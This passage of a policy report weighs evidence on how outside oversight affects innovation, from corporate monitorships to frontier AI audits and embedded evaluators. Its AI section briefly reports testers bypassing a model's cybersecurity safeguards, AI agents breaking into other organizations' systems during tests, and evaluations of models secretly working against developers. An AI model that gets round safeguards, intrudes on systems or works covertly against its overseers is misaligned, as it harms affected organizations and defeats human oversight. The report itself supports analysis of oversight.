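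Some of the research that these rules slow is protective. Morse cites a warning from the scientists Casadevall and Relman that the rules could hold back vaccines and treatments, leaving society more exposed to an attack or epidemic.

### Nuclear inspections and shutdowns

Nuclear safety regulators can inspect a plant while it runs or order it to stop. Berthélemy (2012), in *What drives innovation in nuclear reactors technologies?*, found that patenting of reactor technology rose with inspections and fell with decisions to close a plant temporarily.

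Berthélemy studied patent applications from twelve mostly wealthy countries between 1974 and 2008. Building new nuclear plants, at home or abroad, was associated with more patents, while plant cancellations after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl were associated with fewer.

One explanation is that inspections create demand for better equipment. When an inspector finds a worn valve, the plant's owner has a reason to buy a more durable one, and equipment makers have a reason to design it. A shutdown, by contrast, takes away the revenue that would pay for the valve and makes potential buyers of new reactors wonder whether they will be allowed to run them.

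The data can't confirm this, because nobody assigned inspections or shutdowns at random. A country may have many inspections and many patents simply because its nuclear industry is large. Shutdowns often follow the discovery of a defect, which could put off investors even if the regulator did nothing. The contrast between inspections and shutdowns is still useful because the same kind of regulator holds both powers in the same industry, whereas factories and laboratories, for example, differ in many other ways.

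### Compulsory checks of financial controls

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Its most disputed part, Section 404, requires listed companies to document and test their internal controls, the procedures meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. Managers must file a report on these controls, and the outside auditor also has duties under the section (summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018).

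The law let companies delay compliance if their publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million. Companies just above and just below that line should be similar in most other ways, so researchers can compare them. *SOX Section 404 and Corporate Innovation* (Gao and Zhang, 2018) used this cutoff and found significantly fewer patents and citations at companies that had to comply. The difference was larger at companies that were short of money or faced a high risk of lawsuits.

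Albuquerque and Zhu reached a different conclusion in *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?* They also used the way the law took effect to estimate its impact, and they found no reduction in investment or other risk-taking at small companies that had to comply. Harm should be easiest to find at small companies, since much of the cost of documenting controls is about the same whatever a company's size.

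They also argue that earlier studies could not separate the Act's effects from those of other events at the time. That objection applies to *Did the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Impede Corporate Innovation?* (2016), a working paper that compared companies before and after the Act. It found that patenting declined, especially at fast-growing firms. But technology shares had collapsed shortly before the Act passed, and fast-growing firms were the most exposed to that collapse.

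The two studies that used the exemption could both be right, because they measured different things. If executives had less time for research but the same budget, investment would hold steady while patents fell.

Both results are also open to doubt. A company near the line could try to keep the value of its traded shares below $75 million to put off the expense. If companies with ambitious plans were less willing to do this, the two groups would have differed from the start. Many companies of this size file few patents or none, so the patent result may also depend on how the researchers handled zero counts.

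### French rules that begin at 50 employees

In France, labor regulation becomes much more burdensome once a company has 50 employees. These rules govern employment and don't involve an outside overseer, but they show how any obligation that begins at a certain company size can affect invention.

Suppose a company with 49 employees has an idea that would add 20 to its profits but require it to hire two more people. If crossing the rule's size threshold costs 30, the company does better to drop the idea. If the idea would add 200, the company still gains 170 by pursuing it. A company with 60 employees already bears the cost, so it would pursue either idea. The rule should therefore discourage modest inventions, but not major ones, at companies just below the threshold.

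Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The impact of regulation on innovation*, found that the share of French firms that innovate drops just below 50 employees. Firms of that size also innovate less in response to a rise in demand for their products. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Aghion and colleagues add that the loss occurred only in incremental patents, which improve existing technology. They sorted patents by later citations and the novelty of their text. They also found a shift toward inventions that replace workers with machines, which let a company grow without hiring.

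Companies choose how many people to employ, so those that stay at 49 may be less ambitious to begin with. The evidence on demand partly addresses this objection, because it concerns how companies react to a change they did not choose. The finding on incremental patents means a simple patent count would exaggerate the loss to society.

### Bank supervision and riskier borrowers

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency set up after the 2008 financial crisis, supervises banks with more than $10 billion in assets. *Does CFPB Oversight Crimp Credit?* (Fuster, Plosser and Vickery, 2021) compared changes in lending at banks above and below that size. Supervised banks cut back on mortgages backed by the Federal Housing Administration, which mainly go to riskier borrowers.

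Fuster and colleagues also found that supervision had a benefit, because borrowers who had fallen moderately behind on their payments were less likely to fall seriously behind. A study that counted only new loans would have found the drawback of supervision but not this benefit.

Other rules begin at $10 billion, including limits on debit card fees and mandatory stress tests. The researchers therefore call their estimates an upper bound on the effect of CFPB oversight in their post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics. The comparison also does not capture the effect of the agency's written rules, because these generally apply to banks of every size.

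Comparing supervised banks with exempt ones can also overstate the loss in lending when borrowers switch between them. If a supervised bank makes ten fewer loans and an exempt bank makes those ten loans instead, the gap between the two banks widens by 20 loans, though total lending hasn't changed. Studies of innovation can have the same problem. If a scientist leaves a monitored firm and files the same patents at a comparison firm, the estimate counts the move twice, even though no patents were lost.

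### What makes oversight expensive

Oversight seems to slow work most when people have to wait for permission. A factory can keep running during an inspection, and a chemist can do experiments the day before and the day after one, but a virologist who needs clearance can't begin without it. Some of this delay is avoidable. Laboratories would lose less of a grant to waiting if they could start background checks before the funding arrived, and regulators could shorten the checks by hiring more staff.

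Requiring approval before sale can still be worth the delay when buyers cannot judge quality. Galasso and colleagues cite two studies of such requirements with differing results. Peltzman (1973) found that a 1962 law requiring drug makers to prove that their products worked left society worse off. Grennan and Town (2020) studied coronary stents, small tubes that hold arteries open. They found that the American standard of proof, stricter than the European one, was critical in reducing uncertainty about quality and increasing the use of stents.

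Fixed costs weigh more on small companies, which have less research to spread them over. A compulsory audit that cost every company $1 million a year would equal 20 percent of a $5 million research budget but 0.02 percent of a $5 billion one. Exempting small companies removes that burden but gives companies just below the size limit a reason not to grow. Phasing in the obligations would avoid a sudden jump in cost. In the French example, a company that paid 1 for each employee above 49 would pay 2 for its two new hires and would go ahead with the idea worth 20.

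The evidence that uncertainty about the rules further reduces research and output is weaker, because none of these studies measured uncertainty directly. Uncertainty would help explain why patents fell more at companies that faced a high risk of lawsuits under Sarbanes-Oxley, and why banks withdrew from their riskiest customers under a new agency with no enforcement record. But the banks may have understood the rules and withdrawn because lending to those customers was no longer profitable.

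Differences between the studies could also explain part of this pattern. The weakest evidence of harm comes from studies that used lotteries and measured jobs and sales, while the largest estimated harm comes from a before-and-after comparison during a surge in funding. Only the nuclear study compared two forms of oversight in the same industry. A study that assigned laboratories by lottery to either advance approval or later inspection, then followed their research, would be much more informative than any of these.

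| Organizations under oversight | Was assignment random? | What the study measured | Result | Does it measure innovation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous workplaces in California | Inspections were; the comparison group was not | Employment, sales, survival | Employment +2.7%, sales +0.2%; no significant effects | No |
| US workplaces with high injury rates | Yes | Employment, sales, survival | No significant effects | No |
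| University of California chemistry laboratories | No; wet laboratories against dry ones | Scientific papers | −3%, not significant; less use of unfamiliar hazardous compounds in some laboratories | Yes |
| US research on anthrax and Ebola | No; before and after, with a control organism | Papers, and papers per dollar | More papers, but each cost 2.3 to 5.7 times as much | Yes |
| Nuclear power plants in twelve countries | No | Reactor patents | More with inspections, fewer with temporary closures | Yes |
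| US listed companies under Section 404 | Close to it; exemption below $75 million | Patents and citations | Significantly fewer of both | Yes |
| Small US listed companies under Section 404 | Close to it; staggered compliance | Investment and other risk-taking | No reduction | Only indirectly |
| US banks above $10 billion in assets | Partly; other rules start at the same size | Mortgage lending | Less lending to riskier borrowers; fewer serious payment problems | No |
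| French companies near 50 employees | Partly; companies choose their size | Share of firms that innovate, and type of patent | Lower just below 50; loss only in incremental patents | Yes |

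## What lasts after oversight ends

While monitors were at work, monitored firms committed 18 to 25 percent fewer violations than the comparison firms' record would predict, and they patented about as much as expected. After the monitors left, violations rose back toward their earlier level and patenting fell below the expected level. If the monitors caused both changes, they seem to have reduced violations only while they were present, and most of the loss in patents came after they left.

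The evidence that the benefit faded is reasonably good, but it is much less clear why the patent gap appeared so late or whether it was related to the monitors' departure.

### Violations during and after the monitorship

Gallo and colleagues counted violations using Violation Tracker, a database in which the nonprofit Good Jobs First records penalties issued by 47 federal agencies. From 2000 to 2019, the firms in the sample received 8,820 penalties, an average of 46 each. About 37 percent were for employment offenses, such as breaking wage or workplace safety rules, and 25 percent were for environmental ones, so most of the violations had little to do with the bribery and fraud that usually lead to a monitor being appointed.

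A count of penalties excludes undetected lawbreaking. Penalties can also come years after the offense, so some that firms received during a monitorship were probably for conduct before it began.

The table converts the study's coefficients into percentages. Each row uses a different way of making the two groups of firms comparable.

| Comparison | During the agreement | After the agreement | 95 percent interval for the later figure |
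|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | −23% | −9% | −26% to +12% |
| Firms matched on size, penalty, board and other traits | −25% | −13% | −34% to +13% |
| Comparison firms weighted to resemble monitored ones | −27% | −2% | −24% to +26% |
| Firms paired by the wording of their agreements | −19% | −1% | −21% to +23% |

Most of the benefit probably disappeared. But every interval includes a lasting reduction of about a fifth, so some of the improvement may have survived. The reduction during the agreement is also less certain in the second row, because the monitored firms in that comparison already had 17 percent fewer violations before they signed.

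Gallo and colleagues write that having a monitor meant 8 to 12 fewer violations per firm. They appear to have taken 18 to 25 percent of the average firm's 46 violations, but those 46 built up over 20 years. In the 31 months of an average monitorship, a firm would normally receive about six penalties:

46 × 31/240 = 5.9

A reduction of 18 to 25 percent then means only 1.1 to 1.5 fewer violations per monitorship. Each monitorship costs $30 million to $50 million, so the company pays at least $20 million for each recorded violation it avoids. That could be well worth paying to prevent a large bribery scheme but far too much to prevent a wage claim.

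Violations might also have fallen because other agencies inspected monitored firms less often. Gallo and colleagues counted inspections by the Environmental Protection Agency and found no significant drop. However, among firms that the agency inspected at all, monitored firms had an estimated 23 percent fewer inspections during the agreement, with an interval from 44 percent fewer to 6 percent more. That estimate matches the fall in violations. But inspections were still about 20 percent lower after the monitors left, when violations had risen again, so fewer inspections don't explain the whole pattern.

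Other terms of the agreements may have had longer-lasting effects. Firms that had to change their boards, for example by adding independent directors or a new committee, had 19 percent fewer violations during the agreement and 15 percent fewer afterward than firms without this requirement. Before the agreement, the gap was only 7 percent. A new director or committee can stay on after a monitor leaves, which may be why more of this improvement lasted. Firms that had to tighten their accounting controls had 26 percent fewer violations both during and after the agreement, but most of that gap already existed before they signed.

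### What executives said about ethics

The Justice Department expects monitors to improve a company's ethics and compliance program. Gallo and colleagues looked for signs of improvement in earnings calls, where executives discuss results with investors. They used only the question-and-answer part, where executives have less chance to read from a script.

The researchers started with a few words such as "ethics", "compliance" and "comply". They then used software to search the transcripts for other words that appear in similar contexts, and checked the list by hand. Each company's yearly score is the share of its executives' words that are on the list, with more weight on words that are rare in other transcripts.

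Gallo and colleagues report that the score rose while the monitor was present and returned to its old level afterward. Their estimates don't show that return:

| Change in the ethics score at monitored firms | During the agreement | After the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All calls | +0.261 (t = 1.74) | +0.273 (t = 1.28) |
| Longer calls only | +0.314 (t = 2.16) | +0.339 (t = 1.62) |

Monitored firms' scores were higher by 24 to 28 percent of the average score of 1.107 during the agreement, and by 25 to 31 percent afterward. The later estimates are not statistically significant because they are less precise. Executives may therefore have kept talking about ethics after violations went back up. But Gallo and colleagues say that a separate measure of language about integrity improved and that the improvement then faded.

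They also tested whether the change in norms explains the drop in violations, and concluded that it does. But the estimated effect of monitors through norms is +0.015, which taken literally means slightly more violations, and it is much smaller in size than the main estimate of −0.267. Unless the sign is a misprint, this test gives no reason to think that better norms reduced violations.

### Experienced monitors and longer monitorships

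How much of the effect lasts may depend on the monitor. Gallo and colleagues identified 57 of the 59 monitors. About 72 percent were former prosecutors, and a quarter had been monitors before. Among monitored firms, the ethics score stayed higher after the monitor left if that monitor had done the job before or had stayed longer.

The difference for experienced monitors was 0.98 points, nearly as large as the average score, but it is based on about 14 people and is significant only at the 10 percent level. The study lists twelve features of monitors and monitorships. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, two or more would still be significant at the 10 percent level about one time in three.

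Firms with longer monitorships scored higher after the monitor left, by 0.043 points for each extra month, or about half a point for an extra year. But these firms were already scoring higher before they signed, by 0.023 points for each extra month of their later monitorship, so about half of the difference can't be the result of the monitor's longer stay.

Neither experience nor the length of the monitorship was significantly related to the number of violations. Gallo and colleagues note that this test is weak because it covers few firms and violations are infrequent. Still, the case for longer monitorships is based on how executives talk. An extra year would cost about $12 million to $19 million at the average rate, and Gallo and colleagues do not report whether longer monitorships were associated with a larger loss of patents.

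### A gap that widens steadily

Patents fell behind only after the monitor had left, perhaps because the gap had been widening steadily all along. Such a gap would look larger after the monitorship than during it, even if the monitor's departure changed nothing.

A patent gap that grows steadily from the day firms sign their agreements could roughly produce both of the study's estimates, without any change when the monitor leaves. If the gap between monitored and comparison firms grows by 0.10 a year on the logarithmic scale, or roughly 10 percent a year, it averages 0.13 over a 31-month agreement, which means 12 percent fewer patents. Over the next five years, it averages 0.51, or 40 percent fewer. The study's estimates are 7 percent and 43 percent.

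The monitor might have caused such a divergence, or the firms might already have been on different paths. The second possibility is serious because most of the estimated gap comes from rising patents at the comparison firms. If those firms had better research prospects from the start, the trend would have been the same whether or not a monitor came and left.

### The research pipeline

A temporary cut in research during the monitorship could also make patents fall later. If a company cut research by 20 percent when the monitor arrived, restored it when the monitor left 31 months later, and applied for each patent two years after doing the research, its patent applications would fall two years after the monitor arrived and recover two years after the monitor left.

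| Months since the monitor arrived | Research spending | Patent applications |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 24 | 20% lower | Normal |
| 24 to 31 | 20% lower | 20% lower |
| 31 to 55 | Normal | 20% lower |
| After 55 | Normal | Normal |

Patents are on average 4.5 percent lower during the monitorship, because they fall only in its last seven months. They are 20 percent lower in the first two years after the monitor leaves. The company had stopped cutting research by then, so a researcher who compared only those two periods would wrongly conclude that the harm began after oversight ended.

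This resembles the pattern in the monitor study, but the loss in the study is too large for a temporary cut to explain easily. The estimate covers all the years after the agreement, including any in which patents had recovered. If researchers followed a firm for five years after departure and only the first two were affected, patents would have to fall by 76 percent in those two years to produce an average gap of 43 percent:

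e^(−0.569 × 5/2) − 1 = −0.76

With eight years of data, the fall would have to be 90 percent. Some firms in the sample have that much data, because the monitor at a firm that signed in 2008 would typically have left in about 2011.

The spending figures fit the example poorly too. Most of the gap in research intensity opened before the agreement, so if patents lag spending by two years, they should have started to fall earlier than they did. Spending also doesn't seem to have recovered after the agreement. If it didn't, patents may have stayed low because the companies were still doing less research, which leaves unexplained why they didn't restore their budgets.

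The lag may also be shorter than two years. In a 1986 study of US companies, Bronwyn Hall, Zvi Griliches and Jerry Hausman found no strong evidence of a long delay between research spending and patents. Most of the effect came in the first year or two. Companies often apply for a patent early in a project, before they spend heavily on turning the invention into a product. With a lag of six months, patents in the example would fall from month 6 to month 37 and would be 16 percent lower on average during the monitorship, so the drop would mostly be over by the time the monitor left.

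Hall and her coauthors warned that their data were not very informative about timing, because a company's research budget usually changes little from year to year. Lags also differ between industries. Given what Brav and colleagues found, a long lag is plausible for the 15 monitored firms in chemicals and health care but less plausible for the other 44.

### Lasting caution

If monitors made managers cautious, managers might start fewer new projects. Patenting could stay steady during the monitorship, while existing projects produced results, and decline later. It would recover only when the managers changed their habits or left.

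The return of violations is some evidence against the idea that fear of the monitor made managers permanently careful, since they should then have stayed careful about the law too. But a company can relax its compliance program in a few weeks, whereas an executive who has moved money from research to safer projects may see no reason to move it back. So the same managers could become careless about overtime rules while remaining wary of expensive experiments.

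Gallo and colleagues instead suggest that managers gave up their commitment to ethics because it was holding back innovation. This is hard to accept because patents had barely fallen by the time the monitors left. Managers might have noticed that promising projects were stalling, but then the loss of patents should have stopped growing once they dropped the commitment.

Savings and loan associations offer a test of whether lenders stay cautious after their supervisors leave. In 1983 the regional office that supervised these lenders in Texas and neighboring states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, and many of its supervisors quit. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found in a 2021 study that lenders in the region then took more risks and failed more often than similar lenders elsewhere. The move was unrelated to how risky the lenders were, so this is better evidence of cause and effect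 than the monitor study.

The lenders' caution evidently depended on the presence of supervisors. Violations also returned after monitorships ended, so lasting caution seems less likely in general. However, a lender can make riskier loans immediately, while a research laboratory needs time to find people and ideas. Government deposit insurance also gave these lenders a reason to gamble that research managers don't have.

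### Lost projects and inventors

A company may be unable to restart research even if its managers want to. Suppose a laboratory has ten inventors who each produce four patents a year. If the company cancels a project and four of them leave, the laboratory's output falls from 40 patents a year to 24. Restoring the budget won't bring back their knowledge, and new staff may take years to become as productive.

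This would explain a gap that lasts long after the monitor leaves. It would also mean the loss to society is smaller than the loss to the company. If the four inventors are just as productive at their new employers, society still gets all 40 patents a year. If they retire or move into management, society loses 16 of them.

Gallo and colleagues did not follow individual inventors, so their results can't distinguish between these outcomes. Inventors who left the companies in the hedge fund study did better elsewhere, but people who leave because of a criminal case may not find new jobs as easily.

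### Medical devices under lighter rules

If oversight does lasting damage to innovation, research should stay low after the government relaxes oversight. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) studied what happened when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved certain types of medical device into a less strictly regulated category.

The FDA puts devices into three classes. Makers of the riskiest, Class III, usually need clinical evidence and advance approval, which costs $75 million on average. Makers of Class II devices usually need to show that the device is much like one already on sale, which costs about $24 million and delays the product by ten months. Most makers of Class I devices only have to register. The cost figures come from a survey of 204 mostly young companies, so they may not apply to large manufacturers.

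Rogers found 12 types of device, including soft contact lenses, that the FDA had moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. He compared each with similar types that stayed in their class and with types that the FDA reclassified later. He left out cases in which a manufacturer had asked for the change, because companies might ask when they already have new products ready. Patenting in the cases he left out jumped in the year of the announcement.

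After the move to Class II, patents and applications to sell new devices rose by 140 to 337 percent, depending on the comparison group, from a low base of about eight patents and one new device a year for each type. Later patents also received two to three times as many citations. The reclassified and comparison devices had followed similar trends for a decade before the change, and Rogers found no sign that patents for closely related devices fell to offset the increase.

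The number of new devices jumped immediately, while patents rose gradually and stayed high. Companies apparently had finished some products but delayed releasing them because approval was too expensive. The research behind new patents took longer to build up, which suggests that a study covering only a year or two after oversight ends could miss much of a recovery.

Much of the growth came from companies that were new to the device. For each device type, the number of firms submitting their first device of any kind rose from about 0.1 to 0.7 a year, and innovation increased most at small firms with little regulatory experience. An industry can therefore recover even if the companies that gave up research never return. Within a single monitored firm, there are no newcomers to replace lost projects, although a competitor might pursue the same ideas.

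The move from Class II to Class I had a weaker effect. Patents rose by 62 percent, but the increase wasn't statistically significant in Rogers's preferred comparison. The move from Class III to Class II cut costs much more, so a larger effect there makes sense.

Lighter rules did not clearly make devices more dangerous. Reports of deaths, hospital stays and other serious events rose slightly after the move to Class II, but the rise could be due to chance. Reports fell after the move to Class I. Rogers thinks they fell because makers of Class I devices lose a legal defense against injury claims and so take more care. He found the improvement mainly at large firms, which have more to lose in court. Matthew Fiedler, an economist at the Brookings Institution who discussed an earlier draft, was less confident about the results for the move to Class II. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*,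 he described the evidence on serious events there as mixed and somewhat noisy.

The FDA chose devices that had proved relatively safe, so the results don't apply to new or very risky products. Reclassification also differs from a monitor's departure because it permanently removes an expense from every future product. When a monitor leaves, the ordinary law stays the same and the company knows another offense could bring a monitor back.

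### Stem cell researchers who adapted

Researchers sometimes recover without waiting for a restriction to end. In August 2001 the US government announced that it would fund research on human embryonic stem cells, but only on existing cell lines. Furman, Murray and Stern note in *Growing Stem Cells* that this policy provided the first federal money for the field and that nobody had predicted its form. The policy limited funding and involved no outside overseer, but it shows how scientists respond when a government makes one line of work harder.

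US output in the field then ran 35 to 40 percent below the level the researchers expected, according to a summary by the think tank ITIF (2012). ITIF calls the policy a ban on federal funding, which is misleading because scientists could still use private or state money for newer cell lines, and some federal money was available for the older ones. The shortfall is relative to an estimate of output under a different policy, so output didn't necessarily fall by that much.

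The gap was largest in the first two years and then narrowed, although the limits stayed in place until 2009. Furman and colleagues found that the recovery came from researchers at elite US universities and from those who worked with partners abroad. They could more easily find other money or use a foreign laboratory. Institutions with fewer options may therefore have a lasting loss even after the national total recovers.

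A large company under a monitor has some of the same options. It could move research to a foreign subsidiary, work with a university or buy a small firm that has already made the invention. Patents from such arrangements may belong to someone else, so the company's own patent count could stay low even if the research continued. Adapting this way should be easier when a restriction covers one type of research rather than the whole company.

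### Data that would separate the explanations

The four explanations imply different things about when patents should fall and recover, and most of the data needed to test them already exist.

| Explanation | When patents should fall | When they should recover | Most useful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms differed from the start | Gradually, with no change when the monitor leaves | Unrelated to the monitor | Patents at similar firms that signed under administrations with different policies on monitors |
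| Earlier cuts to research | One research lag after the cut | One research lag after spending recovers | Research spending and patent applications for each firm and year |
| Lasting caution | As older projects run out | When new managers take over | Patents in unfamiliar fields, and the dates when executives left |
| Lost inventors | Soon after people leave | When the company replaces them, if it can | Inventors' names on patents, including patents at later employers |

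Comparing monitorships of different lengths would be especially helpful. Suppose one monitor leaves after 18 months and another after 48. If patents at both firms begin to fall three years after signing, the monitor's departure isn't the cause. If each firm recovers two years after its own monitor leaves, a research lag is more likely. Researchers would need to compare firms with similar offenses, because prosecutors may assign longer monitorships to companies in worse shape.

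The monitorships that the Justice Department ended early in 2025 could provide a cleaner test, because a policy change prompted the review that ended them. But prosecutors chose which ones to end and may have released the companies that had reformed the most. There are also few cases, and patent records for the five years after the monitors left won't be reasonably complete until about 2032 or 2033.

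## Outside oversight of frontier AI developers and its costs so far

Researchers can't yet run this kind of test on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Illinois won't require annual independent audits of these companies until 2028, and the European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine them in August 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI invited in the outsiders who now examine their models. The early evidence on cost comes from contracts, staff numbers and schedules.

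### What the law requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first law in the United States to require outside audits of frontier developers. It covers models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, these developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

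Large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed the plan and met the related requirements. California and New York have similar laws that don't require an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as a listed company does with its financial auditor. The payment can't depend on the findings, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including full versions of documents the developer published with redactions. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on site and may restrict note-taking.

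The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, explain any important departures from the rules and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor has no power to stop a release. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own plan faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, those maximums are 0.2 and 0.6 percent of revenue.

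The developer writes the plan and decides which capabilities it will treat as dangerous. Promising more therefore gives its auditor more to find fault with, so developers may promise less.

A smaller duty begins a year earlier, on 1 January 2027. From then, large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. The statement lists the company's names, offices, major owners and contacts. Under the act, filing doesn't depend on any review of the model, so the duty is closer to registration than to licensing. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

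The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, request access to a model and its source code, and test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a developer to restrict sales of a model or withdraw it, and can fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before a release, so the Act delays a model only if the Commission intervenes or the developer holds the model back for fear of intervention.

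New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and California's existing law on frontier models rely mainly on what developers disclose about their own safety work. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the Illinois audit the state's most significant departure from both laws.

California added two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, but neither requires developers to have an audit. The first, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating expert auditors, called independent verification organizations. Developers don't have to hire one to develop or deploy a model in California. The press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, also describes the framework as voluntary.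 An audit may still help a developer in court, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

From 1 January 2029, the second law requires anyone who offers or conducts certain AI audits in California to be on a state register, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors can't seek a job with a company while auditing it, and they must turn down work if a business or financial relationship could reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

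### Government testers and embedded evaluators

Government testing of American frontier models began by agreement. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first such agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute as voluntary.

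Taxpayers fund both institutes. Neither can stop a release under a voluntary agreement, but both can find problems a company missed. British testers bypassed GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards with a single method that worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and pressure for closer outside checks grew. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea.

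On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). CNBC added that nobody had settled who would fund the evaluators, how much access they would have or who they would report to.

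Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October that six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may speak to the researchers as they would to a colleague, but may not share customer data, privileged legal advice or details of how the models are built.

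METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't block publication, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic gives most evaluators less generous terms. Groups on the lowest of its three levels, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Evaluators on the middle level get more information and can publish without permission.

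Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, and the bank can't remove them. Anthropic invited METR, and nothing it has announced gives METR the power to stop a release.

The consulting firm Accenture is a more awkward choice. Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund the work themselves.

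It isn't clear whether Accenture could audit Anthropic in Illinois, because the act bans a "financial interest" between auditor and developer without defining the term. California's rules for registered auditors explicitly cover business relationships, so they would be harder to satisfy.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, set out the terms:

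| Evaluator | What it will examine | Announced length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Four months, with a team of six |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error | Not given |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
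| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not given |

The evaluators will see some of the material that OpenAI's researchers use, including unfinished versions of models, training data and monitoring records. But they can't use the company's internal messaging system, and they may talk to only some employees. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehavior, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope was narrower. Thezvi concluded that the agreements might satisfy the White House accord but fell well short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised.

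None of the four assessments in OpenAI's voluntary program checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. The Illinois law will add an audit whose main purpose is to check this.

Formal access may also tell outside evaluators little if employees are afraid to talk to them. By October OpenAI had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them told CNBC they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors.

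| Arrangement | Required? | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Access | Can the evaluator stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | From 2028 | The developer | The developer | All materials reasonably needed | No |
| European Commission | Powers since August 2026 | The Commission | Mainly public funds | Documents, models and source code on request | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
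| Government institutes | No | The institute | Taxpayers | Set by agreement | No |
| White House accord | No | The developer | Unsettled | Unsettled | No |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | No | Anthropic | Anthropic pays Accenture; nonprofits may fund themselves | Close to an employee's for METR | No such power announced |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | No | OpenAI | Not announced | Selected models, data and staff | No such power announced |

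### One evaluation from access to report

OpenAI's 2025 release of gpt-oss shows how outside review can work. Anyone can download and modify gpt-oss, so OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain it to have dangerous biological or cybersecurity skills. Testing this required doing the retraining, which takes equipment and expertise that few outside groups have. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company therefore ran the experiments itself and asked outsiders to review them.

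OpenAI first gave the reviewers records of the model's test runs and details of the retraining method. The reviewers sent back structured recommendations, some of which led OpenAI to change its final experiments. OpenAI then published a list of the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others. It says the process took several weeks but doesn't give an exact number or say whether the review delayed the release.

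Under OpenAI's usual terms at the time, assessors signed a confidentiality agreement before receiving any confidential information. OpenAI offered to pay all of them regardless of their results, though some declined. Assessors needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, and under its sample contract, anything they learned from an unreleased model was confidential. A company could therefore hold back an unwelcome finding until after the release, although OpenAI says it reviews publications only for confidentiality and accuracy.

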